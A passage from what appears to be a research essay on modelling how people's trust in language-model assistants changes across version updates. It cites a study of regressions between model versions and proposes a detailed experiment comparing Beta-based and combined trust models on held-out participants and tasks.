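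Some uses of language models also come close to the assumptions of single-task trust models. A programmer who runs automated tests sees at once whether the code passed, and may use the assistant for little else. But the model can still change between versions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open-weight models. In one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed, depending on the model, and the new versions failed between 10 and 17 of those. The old version's confidence was a poor guide to which of these problems the new version would fail.

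The tests would reveal these failures, so a Beta model with forgetting could account for them. Its five parameters are probably enough for small programs with thorough tests, but they would not be enough for a programmer who also asks the same assistant to explain a contract, or whose tests miss important faults.

### An experiment to compare them

Researchers could settle much of this by adapting Bansal and colleagues' design to a language model. For example, 600 people could each make 160 requests over four weeks, across eight kinds of task such as summarising contracts, answering tax questions and writing code with tests. The researchers would prepare and grade the answers in advance, then randomly vary whether each participant sees a confident or doubtful wording of each answer, so that wording and correctness vary independently.

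Participants could accept, edit or check each answer, or do the task themselves. Checking would take time, and wrong final results would reduce their pay. They would get outcome feedback on every answer they checked and on a random tenth of the rest. After every fifth request, they would judge how much of the answer was right and rate their trust in the assistant for that task and one other.

After 80 requests, one group would keep the same assistant, and two others would each get a new version without notice, raising overall accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. The new version would make no new errors in one of these groups, but in the other it would start to fail at two kinds of task that the old version had handled well. The simple model predicts the same rise in trust on every task in both groups if participants notice equal shares of the errors. The combined model predicts that trust will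 fall on the two kinds of task that got worse if participants notice those errors.

The researchers would fit the models to 400 people and six kinds of task, with one improved and one worsened kind left out. They would then predict the trust ratings and actions of the other 200 people on the two kinds they had left out. Each model could use those people's first ten ratings on the other tasks, and all the models would receive the same record of what participants saw and judged. The comparison should include five kinds of prediction:

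- each person's average rating so far
- the Beta model with the rule for choosing actions
- the same model with forgetting
- the full combined model
- the combined model with one part removed at a time

If the combined model predicted better only for the people and tasks used to fit it, its extra parameters would mostly be fitting noise. If it also predicted better for new people on new tasks, removing one part at a time would show which additions were responsible, and any part whose removal made no difference should be dropped.
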